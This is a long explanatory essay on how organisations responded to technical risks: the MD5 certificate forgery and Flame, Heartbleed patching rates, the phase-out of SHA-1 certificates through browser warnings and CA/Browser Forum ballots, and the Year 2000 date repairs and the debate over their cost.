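The researchers attacked RapidSSL to show the risk. RapidSSL's automated system issued every certificate exactly six seconds after the customer confirmed the order, and it numbered certificates in sequence. The researchers could therefore predict a certificate's contents three days before buying it, which gave them time to use a cluster of games consoles to compute a second certificate with the same fingerprint.

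Three weekends of attempts failed because the timing was slightly off or other customers' orders upset the numbering. On the fourth, RapidSSL signed an ordinary website certificate, and the signature was equally valid for the researchers' second certificate. That certificate let its holder issue certificates for any website, which all common browsers would accept. The researchers had spent $657 on certificates. To prevent misuse, they dated the forgery to August 2004 so that browsers would reject it as expired. They presented it in Berlin on 30 December 2008.

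VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, immediately stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates and promised to finish removing it from its other website certificates by the end of January 2009. By June the researchers judged that the major issuers had moved away from MD5 and that it was safe to release their code.

The demonstration achieved in days what four years of papers had not, and nobody was hurt. It helped that the issue was now a specific company's signature on a specific forgery instead of a weakness in a formula. It also helped that very few companies had to act, and website owners did not have to do anything.

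Sotirov and colleagues had listed SHA-1 as an acceptable replacement, but they warned that it would probably fail in the same way before long and noted that SHA-2 was becoming available. Most issuers moved to SHA-1, the nearest fix, and the web had to migrate again within a decade.

Microsoft published a security advisory about MD5 as soon as the forgery became public, but its licensing service for Windows servers went on issuing certificates signed with MD5. In May 2012 security researchers uncovered Flame, a spying program on computers mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had used that service to obtain a forged certificate, dated February 2010, which made their software look like Microsoft's own. An infected computer could then pose as Windows Update and infect others on its network. Stevens analysed the certificate and concluded that the attackers had used an unpublished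 collision method.

Microsoft revoked the certificates behind the forgery within a week of Flame's discovery, but took much longer to block MD5 more generally. In August 2013 it released an optional Windows update that restricted certificates using MD5. It began sending the update to all users automatically in February 2014, nine and a half years after the first collision.

### Heartbleed: a quick patch and an unfinished repair

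A handful of issuers could change the certificates that websites used, but Heartbleed required action from a very large number of website operators. It was a memory error in OpenSSL, free software that much of the web used for encrypted connections. An attacker could send a server a short message while claiming that it was long, and the server would return the message along with the contents of adjacent memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. Those contents could include passwords or the secret key with which a website proves its identity. OpenSSL's developers announced the error and released a patch on 7 April 2014.

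The patch stopped the leak, but a thief might already have the key, so a careful operator also had to get a new certificate with a new key and have the issuer revoke the old one.

Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet repeatedly to track who fixed the error. They estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites with encrypted connections had been vulnerable. The hundred most visited sites had all fixed the error within two days of the announcement, when about 11 per cent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and about 3 per cent remained vulnerable nearly two months after the announcement.

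Few sites completed the rest of the repair. In the month after the announcement, 73 per cent of the vulnerable sites installed the patch, but only 10 per cent replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14 per cent kept the same secret key, so the new certificate gave no protection against a thief who had copied the key. Zhang and colleagues (2014) found a somewhat higher replacement rate in a different sample of certificates, but after three weeks operators had still not replaced 73 per cent of the certificates at risk and had not revoked 87 per cent.

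The fastest part of the response to Heartbleed came before anyone had reported a victim. Durumeric and colleagues searched network records and found no sign of attacks before the announcement, though the first attempts followed within a day. A week after the announcement, the Canada Revenue Agency reported that someone had used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers. By then the largest sites had installed the patch, probably because they knew that anyone could now attack them.

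Warning operators directly also helped. About three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing operators whose machines were still vulnerable despite some of the heaviest news coverage a software error had ever received. They emailed one group first, and it patched at a rate nearly 50 per cent higher than the group they left for later.

Heartbleed also brought money. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who managed its finances. Before the end of April, a group of technology companies that included Google, Microsoft and Facebook promised $100,000 a year each, for three years, to support OpenSSL and similar projects. The money paid people to maintain and check the existing code. The underlying weakness was OpenSSL's use of C, and the move to safer languages remained slow.

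### How long the attention lasts

In January 2005 experts described the flood defences of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale work began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64 per cent in favour. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. Congress provided another $3.6 billion for levees and other flood defences.

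In New Orleans itself, concern faded within two years. Healy and Malhotra cite a survey from late 2006 in which 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, and some repairs had been made in between, but neither is likely to explain so large a drop.

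This loss of interest did not threaten the California money, because voters had approved it all at once. The levee work in New Orleans had no such protection. After Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965, the federal government expanded the work and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

Ordinary disasters seem to change even less. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage received more relief but no detectable increase in preparedness spending, even though federal policy directed some preparedness money to recently hit places for part of the period.

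An incident can also draw attention away from other dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government shifted its attention to terrorism. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Birkland and a co-author studied the failures after Katrina and concluded that this shift had eroded the government's ability to manage disasters, according to *Thomas A. Birkland*, the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of his research.

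## Retiring SHA-1 from web certificates

Browser makers moved most websites off the algorithm by visibly penalizing SHA-1 certificates, though there was no known victim. They started more than two years before anyone announced a collision.

### How a collision becomes a forged certificate

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns an input of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, written as 40 characters. In *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1*, Mill gives the example of a 3.2-megabyte copy of *War and Peace*, which SHA-1 reduces to 40 characters. Changing a single full stop in the novel should produce an entirely different fingerprint.

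There are far more possible files than SHA-1 fingerprints, so some files must share one, and SHA-1 is safe only as long as nobody can find such a collision. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2^80 computations. In *Finding collisions for SHA-1*, Karpman (2018) estimated that this would take about 12.6 million graphics cards a year.

A web certificate ties a cryptographic key to a website, and the issuer signs only the certificate's fingerprint. A browser that receives the certificate computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signed one. The signature therefore fits any other certificate with the same fingerprint, and an attacker can exploit that in three steps:

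1. Compute two certificates with the same fingerprint. One is an ordinary certificate for a site the attacker owns. The other names somebody else's site, or gives its holder the power to issue certificates for any site.
2. Ask an issuer to sign the ordinary one.
3. Copy the signature onto the other, which browsers will now accept.

In 2008, researchers forged a certificate by preparing two with the same MD5 hash and getting an issuer to sign one of them. The attacker has to prepare both certificates before the issuer signs, so an issuer can obstruct the attack by adding an unpredictable number. Matching a certificate that already exists is much harder, and nobody has done it for SHA-1.

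An attacker can forge a SHA-1 certificate for a website that does not use SHA-1 itself. As Mill explains, the browser receives only the forgery, with no indication that the real site has a SHA-2 certificate. A bank that switched to SHA-2 therefore got no protection against forgery until browsers rejected all SHA-1 certificates. *I Don't Accept the Risk of SHA-1* (2015) contrasts this with settings such as strong encryption, which protect a site regardless of what other sites do. In the terms of the earlier example, almost all the benefit of switching was an externality.

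### Nine years of recommendations

In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang published a way to find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 computations, about two thousand times fewer than trial and error needs. That was still too many for anyone to carry out. By 2013 Marc Stevens had reduced the number to about 2^61.

In the year of Wang's attack, NIST recommended moving away from SHA-1 (Peteroy, *Security Advisory 2880823*, 2013). It deprecated the function for government use in 2010 and later barred agencies from using it for new signatures after 2013. In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, recommended that all issuers move to something stronger as soon as possible, but issuers and websites that ignored this advice lost nothing.

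Few followed NIST's ban on SHA-1 signatures. Netcraft reported in *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) that more than 98 per cent of certificates in use on the web in February 2014 still had SHA-1 signatures, as did more than 92 per cent of those issued since the start of that year. NIST's own website had received one of these newer certificates three weeks after the ban took effect. NIST replaced it soon after Netcraft published the article.

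Old equipment was an obstacle for some sites, but a shrinking one. Windows XP could read SHA-2 certificates after an update in 2008, and Android phones could from version 2.3. Even so, Qualys' *SHA1 Deprecation* (2014) cited a survey which found that in September 2014 only 15 per cent of sites used certificates signed with SHA-256, the most common member of the SHA-2 family.

### Microsoft's dates and Chrome's warnings

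Microsoft took the first consequential step in November 2013, when it announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates after 2016. According to Entrust's *Microsoft SHA-2 Policy*, issuers had to stop making SHA-1 website certificates on 1 January 2016, and Windows would reject them from 1 January 2017. Ending issuance would keep attackers from obtaining new signatures to copy. Windows also had to reject existing certificates because anyone who already had a forgery could keep using it for as long as browsers accepted it.

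The use of SHA-2 began to rise, from under 2 per cent of certificates in February 2014 to 15 per cent of surveyed sites in September, though the two counts used different samples. But a website owner could keep a SHA-1 certificate for three more years without visitors noticing.

Google removed that comfort in September 2014. The Chromium Blog announcement gave the aim as moving the web before anyone demonstrated an attack publicly. Chrome, Google's browser, would still open sites with SHA-1 certificates, but it would replace the reassuring lock in the address bar with something worse. How much worse depended on the certificate's expiry date and would increase with each release:

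| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 (November 2014) | Chrome 40 (early 2015) | Chrome 41 (the next release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | No change | No change | No change |
| January to May 2016 | No change | No change | Lock with a yellow triangle |
| June to December 2016 | No change | Lock with a yellow triangle | Lock with a yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | Lock with a yellow triangle | Blank page, as for a site without encryption | Lock with a red X |

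Under Microsoft's plan, a shop that bought a three-year certificate in February 2014 would have no trouble until January 2017. Under Google's, its customers would see a yellow triangle within ten months of the purchase and a red X soon after. The shop could avoid these problems by asking its issuer for a SHA-2 replacement, which most issuers supplied for free, according to Qualys. Google's plan in effect gave site owners, who could fix the problem, a reason to do so right away instead of years later.

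Google also took a risk, because when a browser reports a problem with an important site, Mill points out, people tend to blame the browser and switch to another. The CA Security Council, a group of the largest certificate issuers, objected to the schedule and argued that no practical attack was likely until 2018. It relied on Jesse Walker's estimates, published by the security writer Bruce Schneier in 2012, that a collision would cost about $2 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Mill replied that the estimates were about what criminals could afford, and that governments could already pay $2 million.

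Some readers of Mill's article called Google hypocritical because its own sites still used SHA-1. Google's certificates lasted only three months, so they expired too early to trigger any warning. A short lifetime limits how long a forgery is useful, but it also let Google postpone a change it was pressing on others. Most website owners, who replaced certificates by hand every few years, could not easily do the same.

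In October 2014, after the browser makers' announcements, the CA/Browser Forum adopted the industry's binding rule, *Ballot 118* (2014), which banned new SHA-1 website certificates from 1 January 2016. The stated reason was that software makers had been announcing the end of SHA-1 in their products. Twenty-seven members voted for the ballot, and only the Japanese issuer SECOM voted against it. Kamo (2014) explained in *Ballot 118* that only half of Japan's mobile phones contained the root certificates needed to check SHA-2 sites.

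By September 2015 SHA-1's share of certificate signatures had fallen to about 28 per cent. Chrome's warnings probably caused much of that drop, though Microsoft's deadline was also approaching and many old certificates were expiring anyway. Mutton (2015), in *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm*, still counted nearly a million SHA-1 certificates that October.

### A cheaper attack and a withdrawn extension

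On 2 October 2015 the issuer Symantec asked the Forum to let issuers sign SHA-1 certificates for another year. In *Ballot 152*, Andrews (2015) made the company's case, backed by Entrust, Microsoft and Trend Micro. A few very large customers had thousands of certificates to replace and froze system changes at the end of each year. These customers said they accepted the risk.

A few days later, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015) published *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, a result they nicknamed the SHAppening. SHA-1 reads a file in blocks and updates a running value after each one, beginning from a fixed starting value. The researchers found a collision in the update step, using starting values they chose. Nobody could forge a certificate this way, because SHA-1's real starting value is fixed. But it was the first practical break of all 80 rounds of the update step, and it took only ten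 days on 64 graphics cards. Renting the same computing power would have cost about $2,000.

From the speed of their own attack, Stevens and colleagues estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000, rather than the $700,000 Walker had forecast for 2015. Schneier had thought organised crime could afford $173,000, so by that standard criminals could already afford a collision. Stevens and colleagues urged the Forum to reject the extension.

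The proposal's basic weakness was that the customers were accepting a risk on other people's behalf, since a forged certificate could name any website. Symantec and its backers withdrew the ballot on 12 October, in a one-line message in which Andrews gave no reason. The timing suggests that the new cost estimate was decisive, and Karpman later listed the withdrawal among the effects of the research. The demonstration stopped the industry from loosening a deadline it had already set, which was useful, though a smaller achievement than starting a migration.

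Browser makers also considered moving their SHA-1 cut-offs earlier, Microsoft to June 2016 (*SHA-1 Deprecation Update*, 2015) and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to July 2016. Neither blocked SHA-1 that early.

### Old phones, payment terminals and false dates

Issuers stopped signing SHA-1 certificates for the public web on 1 January 2016, a change that most threatened the people least able to afford new equipment. Cloudflare's *SHA-1 Deprecation* (2015) reported that 98.31 per cent of the browsers reaching its network could handle SHA-2. The remaining 1.69 per cent represented more than 37 million people, many of them in poor or war-torn countries. In China, about 6 per cent of browsers lacked support. Mozilla had already seen Firefox downloads fall when it moved its website to SHA-2, because people with old browsers could no longer reach the download page.

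Cloudflare and Facebook proposed a special class of SHA-1 certificate, available only to sites that could detect old browsers and would serve SHA-2 certificates to all other browsers. Cloudflare had a commercial interest, since it had just built this feature for its paying customers. The Forum did not adopt the idea. Some companies kept using SHA-1 certificates they had obtained before the ban, and Facebook used its own until December 2016.

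Mozilla was more sympathetic to payment companies. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay admitted that it had forgotten to renew some certificates before the deadline. Markham (2016) put the company's request to Mozilla's security community in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, explaining that without nine new SHA-1 certificates, more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working. SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla agreed, with conditions. Mozilla noted in its own account that the deadlines had been public for years.

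Another payment company, First Data, made a similar request that autumn. Mozilla's reply, in the CA/Browser Forum's *SHA-1 exception request* (2016), allowed certificates that expired by the end of the year. Mozilla wanted the time limit partly because of moral hazard, the danger that companies expecting a rescue will prepare less, and partly out of fairness to companies that had met the deadline. Visa, which sets rules for card terminals, had ordered makers to stop selling models without SHA-2 by 30 April 2017 but had set no date for retiring those already in shops. Markham (2016) pointed out in *SHA-1 exception request* that nearly six years had passed since NIST's January 2011 recommendation.

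WoSign, a Chinese issuer that had voted for the ban, evaded it by backdating SHA-1 certificates it signed in January 2016 to December 2015. Mozilla published the evidence later in 2016, and Firefox and Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and from StartCom, an issuer WoSign had bought without disclosing it. Few customers want certificates that set off browser errors, and StartCom announced in 2017 that it was closing.

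### Public collisions arrive after the browsers act

A team from Google and CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, found the first full SHA-1 collision on 15 January 2017 and announced it as SHAttered on 23 February. The collision was a pair of PDF files with different contents but the same fingerprint. According to the EFF, the work took about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations, using 6,500 years of processor time for the first phase and 110 years of graphics-card time for the second. Karpman put the cost of the second phase alone at over $100,000 on the cheapest rented machines, close to the 2015 projection.

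Chrome removed support for SHA-1 certificates around the end of January, only a few weeks before the announcement. Most websites had stopped using them earlier, and SHA-1 certificates had already fallen to 2.5 per cent of those online in November 2016. Microsoft postponed the block in Internet Explorer to the middle of 2017, which left that browser's users exposed for months after the announcement.

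The exposure was limited because the two PDFs had to begin identically. A forger usually needs a chosen-prefix collision, in which the two files can begin differently, for example with the names of two different websites. Gaëtan Leurent and SHAppening researcher Thomas Peyrin announced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in January 2020, after renting 900 graphics cards for two months for about $75,000. By then, the major browsers had refused publicly issued SHA-1 certificates for more than two years.

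### Where SHA-1 survives

Browser makers could force the change only on certificates that their browsers check. Git, which most programmers use to store their code, identifies every file and change by a SHA-1 fingerprint. Its developers began planning a replacement only after the 2017 collision, according to Karpman, and have offered SHA-256 storage as an option since 2020. Subversion, an older system of the same kind, temporarily malfunctioned when people stored the two colliding PDFs in it. The encrypted email system PGP also relied on SHA-1 in places, and Leurent and Peyrin used their collision to forge a PGP identity.

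Private networks lagged as well. Many companies run their own certificate issuers for internal systems, and Microsoft's *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates* exempted these from the block of May 2017. ITPro's *Google shatters SHA-1 prompting calls to pull it from use* cites research from Venafi, a company that sells certificate management, in which 35 per cent of organisations still had SHA-1 certificates at the end of 2016. This is consistent with the 2.5 per cent share of certificates online, because an organisation with thousands of certificates counts towards the 35 per cent if only one uses SHA-1.

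NIST announced in December 2022 that it would retire SHA-1 entirely by the end of 2030. After that, federal agencies will not be able to buy cryptographic products that still use it.

Even issuers of public certificates still used some SHA-1. A few held intermediate certificates, which issuers use to sign their customers' certificates, that carried SHA-1 signatures. Others used SHA-1 to sign their lists of cancelled certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) ended both practices from 15 September 2026, 21 years after Wang's attack. All 26 issuers that voted supported it, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. One minor use is still allowed because an older internet standard requires SHA-1 values as labels for identifying issuers.

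### Why this migration was easier than most

Everyone agreed that SHA-2 should replace SHA-1. It had been a standard since 2002, and nearly all browsers supported it by 2014. Most websites needed only a new certificate, though some also had to update an old server. Because certificates expire, most owners would have had to replace theirs within about three years anyway. C code does not expire, so a company with millions of lines of it has no similar occasion to move to a safer language.

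A few companies also controlled whether major browsers accepted SHA-1. Once Microsoft, Google and Mozilla had all committed to rejecting it by 2017, no issuer could sell a SHA-1 certificate that lasted beyond that date, and no website could find a major browser that would still accept one. Because the three companies had agreed on the date, each risked losing fewer users by enforcing it. Google took a greater risk with its early warnings, which only Opera backed at the time. If Chrome's users had switched to browsers with fewer warnings, Google might have had to back down.

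Compliance was easy to check because anyone who connects to a website can read its certificate and see which hash function the issuer used. Mill built a free page that tested any site, and Qualys, which grades websites on security, stopped giving its top grade to sites with SHA-1 certificates. Browsers could run the same test on every visit without the owner's cooperation, whereas outsiders cannot test a company's private network this way.

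The browser makers had also been through an earlier migration, away from MD5. Google cited MD5 as proof that weaknesses like SHA-1's lead to real attacks. It phased in its SHA-1 warnings partly because its abrupt removal of MD5 had cut off schools and businesses whose network equipment still depended on it. Microsoft set the first date for retiring SHA-1 in 2013, a year after researchers discovered that the makers of Flame had used an MD5 forgery to impersonate its software. Peteroy's announcement for Microsoft cited a certificate that researchers had forged using MD5 and did not mention Flame, so Microsoft may have learned from that demonstration rather than from the attack. Still, the SHA-1 migration is weaker evidence than it first appears that safeguards can be adopted without an incident, because the companies that led it had already seen what happened when the move away from MD5 ran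 late.

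## Repairing the Year 2000 date fault

The Year 2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could postpone, whereas browser makers had to choose an end date for SHA-1 and convince everyone that they would keep to it. Even so, most organisations started late, and people still argue about whether the repairs were worth the money.

### How two digits broke a calculation

Storage was expensive in the 1960s, when programmers often kept data on punched cards with room for 80 characters. They saved two characters on every date by writing 1966 as 66. The practice continued after the need to save space had passed, partly because new programs had to work with old data and partly because few programmers expected their work to last until 2000.

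*Y2K cost savings will prove expensive* uses the dates 1 July 1998 and 1 July 2005 in an example. A borrower whose loan runs between those dates owes seven years' interest. A program that stores only the last two digits of the year subtracts 98 from 05 and gets −93. If the program drops the minus sign, it charges 93 years' interest, which on a $1,000 loan at 5 per cent simple interest is $4,650 instead of $350. If it keeps the minus sign, the bank appears to owe the borrower $4,650.

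The same fault could make a valid credit card look as if it had expired in 1900. Some programs also mishandled 29 February 2000 because their programmers knew that years divisible by 100 are not normally leap years, but not that years divisible by 400 are. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, adds that some personal computers would have restarted with the date 1 April 1980. Thomas ran the international Year 2000 business of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the repairs first-hand but also had a stake in their reputation.

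Organisations could not always repair their systems alone. If a supplier began sending four-digit years to a customer whose program expected two-digit ones, the customer's system could fail even though nobody had changed it. These data exchanges were the hardest part of the problem, according to the National Academies' *Background*, part of a study of how the US Air Force handled the date fault.

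### Warnings that managers put off

Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was replacing its accounting software. Anderson's manager, the head of computer security, noticed that the new package stored years as two digits and would start to fail in 1999, first on 180-day deposits. The bank would spend four years installing the package and have at most four more before it had to start removing it. Senior executives answered that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The manager resigned in February 1987, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

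In January 1988 the US government's standards body "highly" recommended four-digit years for data that agencies exchanged, replacing a 1968 standard that had specified two. Most organisations thought changing their data would cost far more than the threat justified. In 1995 only three people at Air Force level were working on the problem, and one of them later compared persuading senior officers to selling vacuum cleaners. In a British survey of 535 organisations that May, 70 per cent of computing managers but only 15 per cent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem.

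After running two repair projects, Young (2000) described in *Reflection on Y2K* why managers started late. The work earned no revenue. Some managers assumed that new systems must be safe, though Young found one written in 1999 that still used two-digit years. Others planned to hire contractors, whose prices rose as the date approached.

Meanwhile, two-digit years were already causing errors. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds because its records gave her year of birth as 88. An insurer sent out renewal notices for cover that ran from 1996 to 1900. About a tenth of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and Visa asked banks to temporarily stop issuing them.

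Any firm could also demonstrate the fault for itself by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Some of the earlier failures had been real, though minor, incidents, so the Year 2000 repairs were not entirely a case of acting before harm. But most organisations paid for them before anything close to the feared disaster had happened.

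### What made organisations act

Pressure on federal agencies began in Congress, where a House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996 and then graded the agencies on report cards. The Department of Energy credited the report cards with getting senior managers' attention. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, added the problem to its list of high-risk areas in February 1997. From May 1997 the White House budget office required large agencies to report every quarter. In the first reports, only 21 per cent of their most important systems were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

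Companies faced private pressure at about the same time. Thomas reports that by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine banks every month until their card machines worked. Large customers questioned their suppliers. One client of Young's employer wrote test dates into its 1998 contract and could have cancelled if the employer had missed them.

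President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998 and put John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, in charge. The council had little power over private firms, so it worked through trade associations in 25 sectors. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen describes inviting every state to send its Year 2000 coordinator to a meeting, expecting that any governor without one would quickly appoint one. He also advised governors and company presidents to ask at every senior meeting how the work was going.

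Regulators could require companies to act. In April 1998 the agencies that examine American banks set dates for each stage of testing, ending on 30 June 1999. Young says that a few companies committed themselves only when federal examiners made them. In August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, told public companies that the rules against misleading investors covered their Year 2000 readiness. It also acted against brokers that failed to report on their readiness, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

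Companies had avoided helping one another for fear of lawsuits. Their lawyers warned that sharing test results with competitors might break antitrust law and that a mistaken statement about a product could get them sued. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 gave limited protection to companies that shared such information in good faith. The Y2K Act of July 1999 made it harder to sue over date failures and let defendants cite reasonable efforts to prevent them.

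Brown and Campbell (1999), in the Commerce Department report *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, estimated American spending at around $30 billion a year from 1997 and about $100 billion in total. The table assumes $30 billion in each of 1997, 1998 and 1999, with the remaining $10 billion split between earlier and later years.

| Lever | Date | Share of US spending still to come |
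|---|---|---|
| First congressional hearing | April 1996 | More than nine-tenths |
| GAO's high-risk listing | February 1997 | About nine-tenths |
| President's Council | February 1998 | About three-fifths |
| Bank examiners' test dates | April 1998 | Over half |
| Securities regulator's guidance | August 1998 | About half |
| Act protecting shared information | October 1998 | About two-fifths |
| Liability act | July 1999 | About a fifth |

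Neither act can have started the work, though the first probably made the rest of it cheaper. Congress, GAO, the auditors and Visa all acted before most of the money was spent, but the timing does not show how much of the spending was due to them and how much to the approaching date. Some organisations did not need outside pressure. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs by the end of 1996, after seven years and $30 million.

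Because the date was fixed, everybody knew how long they could wait, and customers, auditors and regulators could plan back from the same deadline. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury noted at the time that firms could arrange alternatives in advance because they knew the timing precisely. The White House budget office told GAO that a finite problem with a fixed deadline was much simpler to manage than computer security.

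The incentives to repair the date fault were also stronger than those to replace SHA-1. A company that did not repair its payroll program would fail to pay its own staff, so much of the benefit of the repair went to the company itself. Brown and Campbell treat the problem as an ordinary business risk for most firms and see the case for public pressure mainly in services such as electricity and telephones, whose failure would hurt everyone else.

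### From inventory to contingency plan

GAO and the federal agencies adopted a common method in five stages: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. In practice, the work began with an inventory, because organizations could not repair systems they did not know they had. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas asked 60 computing directors from one large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident. Programmers had changed the software using copies in their own files, left no notes, and since moved on. Young found that firms with poor records spent months working out what they owned before they could assess any of it.

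Organisations then sorted the list by importance. Under federal guidance, agencies had to repair or replace the systems their main tasks depended on, were advised to do the same for those that supported other important work, and could leave marginal ones until later. The Defense Department traced the path that information took through each mission and tested every system along it.

There were three main kinds of repair:

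- **Expansion.** Programmers changed every stored year to four digits. This was the lasting solution and also the most expensive, since every program and organisation that shared the data had to change with it.
- **Windowing.** The data stayed the same, and the program worked out the century from a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. Under that rule the loan runs from 1998 to 2005 and the answer is seven years again. The repair was quicker, but it works only until the window runs out, and connected systems had to use the same window.
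- **Replacement.** A firm bought a new system. Many could not resist adding features, fell behind and cut their testing short.

By Young's account, testing took between half and four-fifths of the effort because firms had to test nearly everything, including their links to customers and suppliers. Firms could not rely on suppliers' assurances. In May 1999, an Air Force base in Mississippi found date errors when it tested systems already declared compliant.

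The last step was planning for failure. Only two of the 52 key processes in GAO's 1997 guide concerned contingency plans. A year later GAO issued a separate guide on them because many agencies clearly would not finish in time. The plans proved useful when a system for tracking nuclear material at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could not transfer its files after the date change. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they had fixed the system.

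Only 13 of the 24 large agencies met the government's target of March 1999, so the other 11 had nine months to catch up before 2000. By December, the budget office counted 99.9 per cent of the large agencies' critical systems as ready.

### What the repairs cost

The Commerce Department's figure of $100 billion came to about $365 per American. Nextgov's *Biggest Y2K costs behind U.S* (1999) reported that spending peaked at about $32 billion in 1998. Two research firms gave higher American totals. International Data Corporation (IDC) put it at $134 billion, and the Gartner Group estimated between $150 billion and $225 billion. The budget office counted $8.34 billion for the federal government alone.

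Estimates of the worldwide cost were even less precise. IDC put it at $320 billion, while the often-repeated figure of $500 billion came from a *Newsweek* journalist. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says the evidence for it is not strong. These totals also include new computers that firms would have bought a few years later anyway, so they overstate the cost of the fault itself.

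Some firms that started repairs late paid less. Repairing a line of code cost $1 or $2 in 1996, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Thomas says it fell to a few cents instead, as programmers developed tools that found and fixed dates automatically. Young was less impressed by the tools, which left firms with more manual work than they had planned for.

### Were the repairs necessary?

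The Australian economist John Quiggin, a public sceptic before and after the date, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on the problem was wasted. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Italy limited its repairs to critical systems, yet it had as little trouble as the United States. So did small businesses and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have repaired faults as they appeared, an approach called "fix on failure", and made advance repairs only to systems that had to run without a break.

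Quiggin also thinks that the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. The Gartner Group had forecast that 35 per cent of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, even though some poorly prepared organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000. That inference is shaky, because financial systems were the first to meet the new date and also among the first that firms repaired. The lack of failures in 1999 could have been a result of those repairs.

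Anderson's evidence is more impressive because it dates from three weeks before the event. In 1998 Anderson had estimated a 5 per cent chance, approximately, of serious national disruption. Cambridge University then surveyed more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which ran laboratories, treated patients and operated aircraft. None of the faults it had found by December 1999 would have seriously affected its work, even if nobody had fixed them before January.

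The Senate committee was surprised by how little went wrong abroad, and offered several explanations. Outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers. Late starters did more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised, using methods and tools that others had paid to develop. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Where repairs were unfinished, companies switched to manual operation or had extra staff standing by, and some set their clocks back.

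The committee had an interest in defending money it had urged others to spend, but some evidence supports its account. According to IDC figures that Thomas quotes, Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of dependence on computers, but the figures suggest that Italy made about half as much effort as the United States, rather than none.

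Cambridge's survey also shows how an organisation could do little and still be safe. Cambridge's large scanners would have failed without new software, but the manufacturers delivered it in time. Small firms that ignored the problem often depended on suppliers that had dealt with it. Quiggin asks why Australia should not then have copied Italy and let others pay. One country could have done so, but somebody had to write the repaired software and the tools.

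Some faults got through anyway. At several American airports, the systems that warn pilots of sudden wind changes stopped working for about two hours. The Pentagon lost the use of a satellite intelligence system, which Thomas blames on a botched repair. The most serious case Thomas describes was in Britain, where a laboratory system used by nine hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. No one found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fix on failure works when a machine stops, but not when it keeps running and gives believable wrong answers.

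The critics' best case is embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, alarms and factory machines. Early in 1999 forecasters expected 2 or 3 per cent of them to fail. By the end of the year testing had brought the forecast down to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate committee. In the meantime, Air Force staff had inspected refrigerators, sprinklers and a Toyota Land Cruiser. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk* reports that some of them said senior officers would accept no risk at all and that staff had to pursue any fault anyone could imagine.

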